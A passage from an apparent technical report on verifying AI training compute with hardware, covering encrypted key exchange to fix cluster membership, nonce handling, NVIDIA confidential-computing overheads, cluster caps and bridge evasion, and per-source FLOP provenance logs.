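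The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink, and only 128 over PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network. This is one reason the network card is an attractive place for a retrofit. Amazon also set a precedent by using its Nitro network cards to isolate customers' virtual machines. But the large cloud companies have their own network protocols and custom cards, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace.

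An interlock on the main data path also has to get faster with each generation of accelerators, whereas a passive sensor could stay the same for years. Petrie and Aarne prefer a design in which the card does its ordinary work while the guarantee processor reads from a buffer on the card and controls the encryption circuits. In a simpler version, the processor would only read the buffer, so the verifier would need another way to confirm where incoming data came from, such as comparing memory logs from the two accelerators.

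In an NVL72 rack, the GPUs exchange most of their data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. Interlocks on the cards would therefore have to treat the sealed rack as a single member of the cluster. The verifier would know which racks were connected, but would rely on the seal and an inspector's count to know that each contained 72 GPUs.

### Why the keys show who is in the cluster

Anyone can plug in a cable without leaving a record, but if data leaves an accelerator only in encrypted form, the device at the other end needs a key to use it. The guarantee processors generate the keys and control which devices receive them, so their records of which devices received each key also show which devices can take part in the computation.

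A verifier can find the whole cluster by joining these records. If A exchanged keys with B, and B exchanged keys with E, all three belong to the same cluster, even if A and E have never been in contact. The records show which devices could communicate, but not which ones did or what they sent, so a cautious verifier would count every device with a key as a contributor.

### Forming a cluster of four

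Petrie and Aarne outline a seven-step protocol. Suppose an operator wants to train a model on four accelerators, A to D, and each must be able to send data to the other three.

1. The operator declares a directed graph of the network, which lists the device IDs and every permitted sender and receiver. Here the graph has 12 arrows: A to B, B to A, A to C and so on.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send data to. A's list is B, C and D.
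3. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its receivers. In the central version, it asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns the keys with a signed approval, which can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the decentralised version, it reads the keys from a table stored on the device.
4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data. Call these keys K_A, K_B, K_C and K_D.
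5. A encrypts K_A three times, once with each receiver's public key, and sends the results to B, C and D. The other three do the same with their own keys.
6. Each guarantee processor decrypts the three session keys it has received. It can also check that the authority has approved the senders.
7. Each guarantee processor loads the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data, and training can begin.

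An undeclared accelerator, E, could tap the cable between A and B, but it couldn't decrypt the traffic. It also couldn't contribute results, because B would reject data that E had encrypted with the wrong key.

In a working version, each guarantee processor would also need to sign the session keys it sends in step 5. Otherwise, anyone could encrypt a false session key with B's public key, which isn't secret, and claim to be A. If each processor signs every message separately, the four devices make and check 12 signatures in total.

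The choice in step 3 determines what outsiders learn. With central approval, the authority learns how a cluster is configured before any work starts. That would be useful for a treaty, but it would also let the authority hold up a company's training runs. With local tables, an operator can form a cluster without telling anyone, and the guarantee processors can later sign a claim about its size. Somebody still has to compile the tables. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so that anyone can check whether the tables match.

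### One key for each sender

The protocol gives each sender a single session key, which all its receivers share. It could instead use a separate key for each arrow in the graph. For four accelerators, the two approaches compare as follows.

| | One key per sender | One key per arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys in the cluster | 4 | 12 |
| Public-key encryptions to share them | 12 | 12 |
| Public-key decryptions | 12 | 12 |
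| Times A must encrypt a message meant for all | 1 | 3 |
| Session keys that D holds | 4 | 6 |
| Traffic exposed if D is compromised | Everything A, B, C and D send | Only traffic to or from D |

Sharing a key reduces encryption work during training. When an accelerator sends the same data to many others, as often happens, it needs to encrypt that data only once. Sharing a key doesn't reduce the public-key work, because A still has to send K_A to three devices.

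The drawback is weaker protection if an attacker breaks into one device. An attacker who breaks into D can use its keys to read what A sends to B, even if A never meant D to have it. They can also forge messages from A to B, because any device that can check a message encrypted with K_A can also create one. With a key for each arrow, the attacker could impersonate D or send D false messages, but couldn't interfere with traffic between the other three.

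Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally sign a hash of its recent traffic with its private key. D has K_A but not A's private key, so B would discover that A's signature didn't cover the forged messages. This would expose forgeries afterwards but wouldn't stop D from reading the traffic. The devices would also need a way to handle packets lost in transit, which would otherwise look like tampering.

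If each of n accelerators sends to all the others, sharing the keys takes n(n − 1) public-key encryptions. For 100,000 accelerators, that is about 10 billion encryptions, or about 100,000 per device. Petrie and Aarne note that a central service could reduce this work. Having each accelerator send to fewer others would also reduce it. For example, four accelerators in a ring, where A sends only to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, need four encryptions instead of 12. Engineers often use rings like this to add up gradients.

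### Encrypting without repeating a nonce

The protocol encrypts the traffic itself with AES-GCM, a standard method of authenticated encryption that hides the data and lets the receiver detect any change to it.

AES is a function that uses a key to turn one 16-byte block into another that looks random. The sender doesn't apply it directly to the message. It applies AES to a nonce, a number used only once with that key, joined to a counter that goes up by one for each block. This produces a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the message:

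Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i)

Pᵢ is the i-th block of the message, Cᵢ is the encrypted block, K is the key and N is the nonce. ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again to recover the message. The stream doesn't depend on the message, so hardware can prepare it in advance and add almost no delay.

The GCM part calculates a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. The receiver calculates its own tag and rejects the message if the two differ. The tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as the address a switch needs to forward a packet.

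If a device uses the same nonce twice with one key, it produces the same stream twice. Suppose part of the stream is 1100 and the two messages are 1010 and 0110. The encrypted versions are 0110 and 1010. An eavesdropper who combines them with XOR gets 1100, which is also the XOR of the original messages, because the stream cancels out. Anyone who knows or guesses one message can then calculate the other. Repeating a nonce also lets an attacker work out the secret value behind the tags and forge messages. Forgery is the worse problem for a verifier, because it would let an undeclared machine contribute to the training run.

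*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's hardware uses a 96-bit nonce that changes with every message. The sender and receiver each keep their own count, so if an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver's count has advanced and the tag no longer matches. When the nonces run out, the software replaces the key to avoid reusing a nonce with the same key.

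Generating nonces with a counter is much safer than choosing them at random. An accelerator that sends 900 gigabytes a second in four-kilobyte packets needs about 220 million nonces a second. At that rate, a 96-bit counter would not repeat for trillions of years. With random 96-bit nonces, the chance of at least one repeat would reach about 40% after two weeks.

In the cluster protocol, A uses one key for all its receivers, so its nonce counter also goes up when it sends to C or D. B therefore can't predict the next nonce by adding one. A would have to include the nonce in each packet, and B would have to reject any nonce it had already seen.

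### Switches that do arithmetic

An ordinary switch can forward encrypted data without a key. But some switches also add up the gradients passing through them, so that each accelerator doesn't have to collect and add the others' gradients itself. NVIDIA says this can halve the traffic needed to sum gradients and cut the time for tensor-parallel work by up to 20%.

A switch must decrypt numbers encrypted with AES-GCM before it can add them, so it has to join the cluster as a member, with its own guarantee processor, keys, attestation and enclosure. If accelerators A to D send their gradients to a summing switch S, which returns the total to each of them, the graph has eight arrows and five session keys. This requires less public-key work than the original cluster, but an attacker who compromises S can read every gradient and change the total.

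Current confidential hardware restricts some shortcuts for sharing data between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that on NVIDIA's B200 servers, confidential mode blocks a feature that lets switches copy one GPU's data to several others, so software that relies on this feature has to use another method.

### Replacing a failed device

Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,000 GPUs, was interrupted about once every 2.8 hours. Newer hardware copes better with faults, but at the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every 27 minutes. Only some interruptions require a new device, but the protocol still has to handle replacements quickly.

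Suppose D fails and a spare, E, takes its place. The quick solution is to keep the existing keys. A, B and C each send their session key to E, and E sends its key to them, which takes six encryptions. But D still has the old keys, so anyone who takes D away for repair and extracts them can read everything that A, B and C send from then on. E could also decrypt any recordings of what A, B and C sent before it joined. The safer solution is for all four members to generate new keys, which takes 12 encryptions again. In a cluster of 16,000 devices where each sends to every other, replacing all the keys would take about 256 million encryptions.

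Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in encrypted group chats, where people join and leave and their phones may be compromised. Their solution is continuous group key agreement, which lets a group keep changing its shared secret without starting again. The best-known version is Messaging Layer Security, an internet standard published in 2023. It arranges the members at the ends of a binary tree, with a secret at each branching point. Each member knows only the secrets on the path from its position to the root. To change the group's secret, a member replaces the secrets along its path and encrypts each new one for the neighbouring branch. The number of encryptions therefore grows with the height of the tree, and is ideally about 14 for 16,000 members.

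This could make replacements take much less work in a large cluster, but it isn't a complete substitute for Petrie and Aarne's protocol. Everyone in the group shares the root secret, so the method alone can't support a rule such as "A may send to B but not to C". It would suit groups of accelerators that all exchange the same gradients, while the directed graph would govern traffic between groups.

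Whichever method the designers choose, a device should generate a new session key every time it restarts, because resetting its counter while keeping the old key would repeat nonces. The operator should also declare spare devices in advance, because if the authority took an hour to approve each replacement, a cluster with several failures a day would spend much of its time waiting.

### How much encryption costs

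Petrie and Aarne estimate how much arithmetic it would take to encrypt an H100's traffic. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations to all the data, which they approximate as 50 operations per byte. The tag adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They compare this with the H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit integer operations a second:

share of capacity = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

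| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Share of the H100's arithmetic capacity |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 | 3.4% |
| Memory | 3,000 | 11.4% |
| PCIe | 128 | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's formula for PCIe has a misprint that repeats the memory bandwidth instead of giving the PCIe bandwidth. Their answer of 0.5% is correct for a PCIe bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second.

These order-of-magnitude figures for the size and power consumption of the encryption circuits show why encrypting traffic at the edge of a sealed box is more practical than encrypting everything between a chip and its memory. They don't measure how much training will slow down, because a dedicated circuit can encrypt data while the rest of the chip keeps calculating.

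### Checking only some of the traffic

If an interlock isn't powerful enough to encrypt everything, it could send all traffic unencrypted and authenticate a random sample of it. When two devices connect, they privately share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks get genuine authentication tags, for example one in 100 on average. The sender attaches fake tags to the other blocks, so an attacker can't tell which tags are real. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine ones.

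If the sender puts genuine tags on a fraction s of the blocks, and the receiver checks a fraction r of those, the chance of detecting at least one of m altered blocks is

1 − (1 − sr)^m

Suppose one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of them. Each altered block then has a 0.5% chance of detection. An attacker who alters 100 blocks has a 39% chance of being caught, which rises to more than 99% for 1,000 blocks. If each block is four kilobytes, 1,000 blocks hold only four megabytes. The gradients of a large model run to hundreds of gigabytes, so an attacker who altered blocks to carry a second cluster's gradients would almost certainly be caught.

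However, a single altered block would probably go unnoticed, and one block might be enough to falsify a FLOP count. Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating important messages such as these counts. They also warn that an attacker could learn which blocks matter by measuring when the encryption circuits are active, so the circuits should run constantly. If the receiver reacted immediately to a bad tag, the attacker could use a spare device to test which changes would go undetected. The receiver should therefore wait an unpredictable time before responding.

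Authentication alone would stop an undeclared accelerator from contributing to a training run, but the accelerator could still read the traffic. That may be acceptable to a verifier counting FLOP, but probably not to the model's owner, because anyone tapping the network could copy the weights. Petrie and Aarne also find the security of partial checks much harder to reason about. Authentication alone seems best as a stopgap for hardware that can't encrypt at full speed.

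### What NVIDIA's hardware encrypts

Links between CPUs and GPUs were encrypted before links between GPUs. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA's confidential mode for eight-GPU servers encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. Attestation still covers the server's four NVLink switches as well as its GPUs.

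The next generation, Blackwell, has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. Software support came later. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) listed only single-GPU confidential modes for Blackwell. A user later confirmed in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight-GPU B200 systems were working with a newer driver. NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks are further limited because they use its Grace CPUs, which don't support confidential computing.

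The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack, so all the rack's GPUs and CPUs can belong to one TEE. According to NVIDIA, it encrypts the links between GPUs, between CPUs and GPUs, and to other devices such as network cards. The trade press article *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that cloud companies including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

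NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin TEE as covering the rack, and doesn't say that the protection extends automatically across the network to other racks. Vera Rubin's network card, the ConnectX-9, supports attestation and has circuits to speed up two standard encryption protocols, IPsec and PSP, which can protect traffic between GPUs in different racks. An operator can choose to encrypt that traffic, but a verifier would need evidence that the operator had done so and that only declared racks had the keys.

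Even inside a server, encrypted links don't currently give a verifier a reliable list of members. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested B300 servers, in which the operator uses software called Fabric Manager to divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Attestation doesn't identify this software or include the routing tables it loads into the switches. A customer can confirm that its GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode, but has to trust the operator's account of how the switches connect them. Adding Fabric Manager and its routing tables to the attestation report would bring this hardware much closer to what a verifier needs.

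Like Intel and AMD, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. But Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's encryption should defeat a device inserted into a connection to copy the data.

### Measured overheads

In early tests, training on several GPUs was much slower in confidential mode. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that confidential mode slowed training on four GPUs by a factor of 3.29 for ResNet50, a small image model, and 42.36 for GPT2-Large, a language model. The main cause was encrypting and authenticating the traffic between GPUs. Going from two GPUs to four tripled the number of these operations, as expected in a ring, where summing the gradients takes 2(n − 1) steps for n GPUs, or two steps for two GPUs and six for four.

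Blackwell's encryption circuits have made a large difference. In its B200 benchmark, the company Confidential.ai ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode made training on eight GPUs 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of encrypted communication between the GPUs. Answering users' queries with a well-configured system involved less communication, so it was only about 3% slower on eight GPUs and 1.5% slower on four. Poor configurations were 30% to 40% slower, so operators who simply switch on confidential mode may see a much larger slowdown.

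The connection between CPU and GPU remains a bottleneck. On a B300, Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed, but transfers from CPU to GPU fell from 55 gigabytes a second to 11. The slower transfers hardly matter for training text, which takes up little space, but they could matter when a cluster has to reload the model after a failure. Loading one large model took 287 seconds with standard software and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang rewrote the loading program to use several secure channels at once. They also measured 510 gigabytes a second between two GPUs over NVLink in confidential mode.

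Confidential.ai and Phala, Yin and Wang's company, both have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but their tests include results unfavorable to it. A more important limitation is that neither study measured traffic between servers. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that a Vera Rubin rack will perform nearly as well with encryption as without it, which is plausible given the Blackwell results. The slowdown for a training run across hundreds of racks is still unknown.

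### Limiting the size of a cluster

If guarantee processors control the keys, they can also limit how many accelerators are connected. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses two ways to do this.

The first is a fixed set, in which the manufacturer or a regulator assigns each accelerator to a pod. Accelerators can communicate at full speed within their pod, but only very slowly with anything outside it. A pod can still answer users' queries, since text takes up little bandwidth, but it can't easily combine with other pods to train a larger model. The main practical problem is repairs, because a pod's membership is not supposed to change. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to replace a broken accelerator securely.

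The second is an adjustable cap. Each accelerator checks the identity of the others before exchanging data, and connects to only a certain number of them. A regulator can raise or lower the cap, which makes this more flexible, but capping each accelerator's direct connections doesn't limit the size of the cluster. In a ring, every accelerator communicates with only two others, so thousands could train together under a cap of two. Accelerators, network cards and switches generally have information only about their immediate neighbours, so to enforce a limit on the total, somebody has to examine the whole graph of connections, as the central authority could do in Petrie and Aarne's protocol.

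The operator's own management software already has much of this information. But O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on it, because it might be easy for the operator to tamper with. Large clusters also use equipment from many suppliers, each with different software.

### Bridges between clusters

An operator could get around either kind of limit by building a bridge between pods. Suppose it trains a copy of the same model in each of two pods of the permitted size and needs to average their gradients after every step. It could compromise a few accelerators in each pod and connect them with hidden cables. These accelerators would add the other pod's gradients to their own and pass on the total. The uncompromised accelerators would accept the total because it would arrive in correctly encrypted messages of the usual size from declared members.

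The bridge doesn't need much bandwidth. For a model with 400 billion weights, two-byte gradients and 10-second training steps, each pod has to send 800 gigabytes per step, or 80 gigabytes a second. One GPU's network connection in a Vera Rubin rack can carry 200 gigabytes a second.

Splitting the model makes the attack somewhat harder. If each copy is spread over 100 accelerators, each normally handles the gradients for only its own slice, so a simple bridge would need 100 compromised accelerators in each pod. In a pod of 10,000, that is 1%, and an inspector who examined 100 at random would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, provided the tampering was visible. Examining 300 would raise the chance to 95%. Still, compromising 1% is far easier than compromising all of them, which is why O'Gara and colleagues consider bridges a particular weakness of membership limits.

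The operator might not have to break into an accelerator if data can leave by another route. O'Gara and colleagues point out that it could leave through the CPU, which has its own network connection. They suggest adding delay to the PCIe link from the accelerator to the CPU, but an interlock that covers every route out of the enclosure would be more reliable.

Slow external links are a good defence only while training needs fast ones. With the pods limited to one gigabyte a second, exchanging 800 gigabytes would take 800 seconds, which is too long if they have to do it at every 10-second training step. But researchers are developing methods of decentralised training that communicate much less. If the pods needed to exchange gradients only once every 100 steps, they would have 1,000 seconds to do it, and the slow link would be enough. Companies also have legitimate reasons to train across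 several data centres, so a verifier can't treat every long-distance connection as a sign of cheating. It has to find out what data is crossing the connection and how much computation went into producing it.

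## Provenance records: tracking the computation behind each result

In the flexHEG design, each guarantee processor attaches a provenance record to the data leaving its accelerator, a signed note of which inputs went into the data and how much computation produced it. Petrie and colleagues, who call these records receipts, describe a chain of them that traces a finished model back to its initial random weights. Their scheme for clusters is a sketch. Software that signs records of whole training jobs already exists, though companies have mostly demonstrated it on small jobs.

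### From detailed records to a short claim

A low-level record might contain hashes of the input data, the amount of data, the operations performed and the number of FLOP they used. A developer would not want a rival to read millions of these records, so the guarantee processors combine them into claims that reveal less.

Suppose accelerators A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result K, and the guarantee processor beside each one has signed a record of its contribution. One guarantee processor collects the three records, checks the signatures and adds up the numbers. It can then sign the claim "K took X + Y + Z FLOP". If the rule sets a limit of L FLOP, the processor can instead sign "K took less than L FLOP". A verifier who receives only this second claim doesn't learn the total, or even how many accelerators took part.

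The verifier can't redo the addition, so it needs attestation that the guarantee processor was running approved firmware. The parties should also agree on the limit L in advance, because a verifier that could keep asking about new limits could halve the range of possible totals each time. Ten answers would narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand.

Short claims are also hard to combine. If two models each took less than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third model built from both might have taken up to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on how much of their training history the first two share. The prover therefore has to keep the detailed records, even if it never shows them to anyone.

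This works only for claims that a program can check. Nobody can yet define "this model is safe" precisely enough for a guarantee processor to sign it. For such questions, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the verifier's representative read the low-level records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually do this job, and the parties could then delete everything except its conclusion.

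### Counting FLOP across a cluster

Adding up X, Y and Z is easy when three accelerators each contribute once. In training, accelerators send results back and forth thousands of times, and the same work can reach one accelerator by many routes. Petrie and Aarne propose an algorithm that handles this without a central accountant:

1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again. Otherwise, the results of earlier work could stay in memory while the count went back to zero.
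2. Each interlock generates a new session ID and starts a log with a count of zero for that ID. It raises the count as its accelerator works.
3. Before an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock sends its entire log, which has one count for each source that could have influenced the data.
4. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. It adds any source it didn't already have, and for every other source it keeps the higher of the two counts.

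If L_A is the sender's log and L_B is the receiver's, the merge for every source s is

L_B[s] ← max(L_B[s], L_A[s])

with a missing source counting as zero. The total computation behind B's data is the sum of all the counts in L_B.

Petrie and Aarne use an example to show why each source needs its own count. A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B. B does another 1,000 FLOP and sends its result back to A.

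| Event | With a single running total | With a count for each source |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 FLOP | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

The single total counts A's work twice, and the error grows with each exchange. If A and B kept exchanging data without doing any more work, the total would go from 5,000 to 8,000 to 13,000, and after ten round trips A's total would be almost 29 million. Keeping the higher of the two totals would give the right answer here, but it wouldn't always work, because a single number can't show whether two totals include the same work. If A and B had done their 2,000 and 1,000 FLOP independently before combining the results, it would give 2,000 instead of 3,000.

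### Repeated and reordered messages

A source's count never falls during a session, so the higher of two counts is always the more recent. If a log arrives twice, the second copy changes nothing, because max(x, x) = x. If an old log arrives after a new one, the receiver keeps the higher counts it already has. An interlock can merge several logs in any order, as long as it merges each one before releasing the accompanying data to the accelerator. The encrypted links described earlier stop the operator from attaching an old log to new data.

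Computer scientists have used nearly the same method since the late 1980s, when Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern independently proposed vector clocks. These help establish which events in a network of computers could have influenced which others. Each computer keeps a list with one counter for every computer in the network and adds one to its own counter whenever something happens. It sends the list with each message, and the recipient compares it with its own list and keeps the higher value for each computer. One event could have influenced another if their lists differ and no counter in the first event's list is higher than the matching counter in the second's.

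The FLOP log counts operations instead of events, and adds up the counters instead of comparing them. Some databases that keep copies in several places already count this way, for example to total the "likes" on a post, so the mathematics is well understood. However, these databases generally assume that every computer follows the rules.

A compromised interlock could corrupt provenance records by leaving entries out. If it joins two groups of accelerators, it could pass results from the first group to the second and delete the first group's counts from the log. Signatures on the individual counts wouldn't reveal that an entry is missing. Inside a tightly connected cluster, the missing counts would probably arrive by another route, but a bridge between two groups might be the only route.

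Errors that raise a count are easier to deal with but could be very disruptive. If a fault or a saboteur raised one count to 10^30, every interlock that received it would keep it, because the merge never lowers a count. As a result, a cluster with an enforced limit might stop. An interlock could guard against this by rejecting any count higher than the accelerator could have reached since its session began.

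### The size of the log

Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for each session ID and 12 for its count. An accelerator doing 10^16 FLOP a second would overflow an eight-byte count in about half an hour. At 28 bytes per source, a million sources take up 28 megabytes, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30. They consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

That is reasonable for the total traffic in a training step, but the algorithm puts a log in front of every transfer, and many transfers are much smaller. Consider again a model with 400 billion weights and 800 gigabytes of gradients, with each copy spread over 100 accelerators. Each accelerator handles eight gigabytes of gradients. To sum them in a ring, it cuts its share into as many pieces as there are copies of the model and sends one piece at a time. With N accelerators and G bytes of gradients in total,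 each piece has G/N bytes and each log has 28N, so

log size ÷ message size = 28N² / G

| Accelerators | Log | Message | Log relative to message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 MB | 80 MB | 0.35% |
| 100,000 | 2.8 MB | 8 MB | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 MB | 0.8 MB | 35 times as large |

Engineers usually avoid a single ring this long, and a larger model would have larger messages. But the overhead grows with the square of the cluster's size, so the simple version of the algorithm looks impractical for the largest clusters.

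Sending only the counts that have changed would make the log much smaller, provided the counts stay fixed while accelerators exchange gradients. Each accelerator in a ring of a million sends about 20,000 messages per training step, and its count would normally keep changing because it is always working. To prevent this, its interlock could add an allowance before the exchange begins for the FLOP expected before the exchange ends. Each count would then need to cross each link only once per step, producing 28 megabytes of log for about 16 gigabytes of gradients, or 0.2%.

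Sending only changes makes the system less tolerant of errors. The next full log makes up for a missing one, but if a message containing only changes goes missing, the receiver may never get those counts and would report too low a total. The interlocks would have to confirm that each change had arrived, as some versions of vector clocks do.

The log could also have fewer sources if some devices summarised the counts for a group, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. If each sealed 72-GPU rack counted as one source, a million GPUs would need about 13,900 entries, or 0.4 megabytes. Each rack would need a single shared log. NVLink bypasses the network cards, so anything that entered through one card might have influenced anything that left through another. Each rack would also need one official counter, because if two devices added up the group's counts from different, partly outdated information, keeping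 the higher sum could miss some of the work.

Restarts make the log longer because each one creates a new session ID. If Meta had power-cycled all 16,000 GPUs after each of the 466 interruptions to its Llama 3 run, the final log would have listed about 7.5 million sessions and taken up 209 megabytes. Replacing only the failed device each time would have added 466 entries. An operator who reloads saved weights after a failure must also restore the signed log, or the count will omit the work done before the failure.

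### Data sent while the accelerator is still working

Because the log is sent before the data, it omits any computation the accelerator does while the data is being sent. Sending 8 gigabytes at 200 gigabytes per second takes 40 milliseconds, during which an accelerator running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs another 4 × 10^13 FLOP. The last part of the data might depend on that computation.

Petrie and Aarne solve this by having the interlock add an allowance to its own count before sending the log. If the accelerator uses up the allowance before the data has finished leaving, the interlock halts the transfer. It also holds back any incoming data until the transfer ends, so that other accelerators' uncounted work can't influence what is being sent.

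The allowance doesn't accumulate, because the receiver replaces each source's old count with the new one instead of adding them. Suppose the true count is 1,000 and the interlock adds 50, so the receiver records 1,050. If the true count has reached 1,040 by the next transfer, the interlock sends 1,090, which replaces the 1,050. The error is never more than one allowance per source. Even with a million sources and an allowance of 5 × 10^13 each, the total would be at most 5 × 10^19 too high, which is negligible beside a limit of 10^26.

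Holding back incoming data is a bigger problem because accelerators normally send and receive at the same time. In a ring, they may pass on the beginning of a sum while the rest is still arriving, but this rule would make them wait for each piece to finish. Small pieces would shorten the waits and require less interlock memory, but each piece needs its own log. The log could follow the data instead, but then the receiver would have to hold the data until the log arrived. Petrie and Aarne don't estimate how much either arrangement would slow training.

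### When every accelerator depends on every other

After the first gradient exchange in data-parallel training, each accelerator's weights depend on work by all the others, so every log lists the whole cluster. The total work recorded in each log is also nearly the same, differing only by the work done since the last exchange.

For a run like this, the operator could get much the same answer by adding up all the accelerators' counts whenever it saved the model. Petrie and Aarne prefer the running log because a cluster-wide tally would have to handle accelerators that unexpectedly go offline. If an accelerator fails, the last counts it sent are already in the other accelerators' logs.

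The separate counts are more useful when a cluster runs several jobs. If half the accelerators train one model and half train another, their logs stay separate, and the operator can show that neither model includes the other's computation. But the algorithm counts all work that could have influenced a result, whether or not it did. Suppose each job has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the limit is 10^26. One status message between the jobs would bring the receiving job's total to 1.2 × 10^26. To prevent this, operators would have to keep jobs strictly apart, including their scheduling and monitoring software, or designers would have to exempt some small messages and ensure that nobody could use them to pass on results.

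An accelerator's own count has the same limitation. It includes everything the chip has done since it was last turned on, so an operator has to power-cycle the accelerators between unrelated jobs.

### Where the local count comes from

The algorithm assumes that each interlock has an accurate, up-to-date count of its own accelerator's FLOP. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to get one.

Many accelerators have performance counters that record how many operations of various kinds the chip has done. These counts could be precise, but they come from the chip that the verifier wants to check. O'Gara and colleagues propose that a secure part of the chip collect and sign the measurements. They warn that an attacker might tamper with the meter, and the device would then sign a false number. If the guarantee processor is on a separate card, an attacker might also alter the reading on its way to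 that card.

The guarantee processor could instead calculate the FLOP from the programs sent to the accelerator. For example, multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOP. The count is reliable only if the accelerator runs the programs it receives and the guarantee processor examines all of them. Counting from a declared graph of the whole computation has similar requirements.

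Power use is harder to fake without altering the hardware, but it gives only a rough estimate of the computation performed, because the energy per operation depends on the chip, the number format and the data. It would be most useful as a check on the other methods, since an attacker would then have to falsify several measurements and keep them consistent.

A cruder method needs little trust in the accelerator. The guarantee processor could estimate the computation by multiplying the time since the session began by the chip's maximum speed. The estimate would be too low only if the operator ran the chip faster than its rating, but it would usually be much too high. Large training runs often reach only about 40% of the maximum speed, so an operator would hit a limit of 10^26 FLOP after about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of real work. Some operators might accept the overestimate in return for a simpler device.

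The parties must also agree on how to count operations. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a rule counts both equally, switching to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the count for the same time on the same chip. Ideally the rule would give each format a weight, and every guarantee processor would use the same weights.

### Work that the log misses

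Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that the log may omit work on messages that an accelerator never sends. Their example is failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that developers use as training data.

Suppose 1,000 accelerators each spend an hour on a hard problem, and only one finds a solution, which it sends to the cluster training the model. The log includes that accelerator's work, including any failed attempts during the session, but not the work of the other 999, even though the operator might not have had a solution to send without them. If each of the 999 had sent even a short message reporting failure, the algorithm would have counted their work too. An operator could therefore reduce its recorded total by having unsuccessful accelerators send nothing.

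People can also transfer results by hand, without the log recording it. For example, a team might train 50 small models to find the best settings for a large one, then type in those few numbers. The large model's log would not include the FLOP used for the small ones.

Whether these gaps matter depends on the rule. Omitting the settings search may be acceptable if the rule limits only the computation that directly produced a model's weights, but it would be a large loophole if the rule limits research as a whole. Closing that loophole requires accounting for everything the hardware did, including work that produced nothing, and a record attached to the final model isn't enough for that. Data from outside the cluster can also take computation to produce that the cluster's own records don't show, so the log lists that data as a separate source.

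### What a FLOP total leaves out

Even a perfect total of a cluster's operations gives little information about what the cluster computed. Running a weather simulation, training a new language model and answering customers' questions for a month could all take the same number of operations. A total is useful for enforcing a limit only if models below the limit are generally less dangerous than those above it.

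That assumption is becoming harder to defend. The United States once required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had used less than this, often far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, and calls it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computation. A commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more. Even so, a limit of 10^26 would miss many advanced models, and a lower one would cover many more developers and clusters.

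Other single measures also have gaps. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

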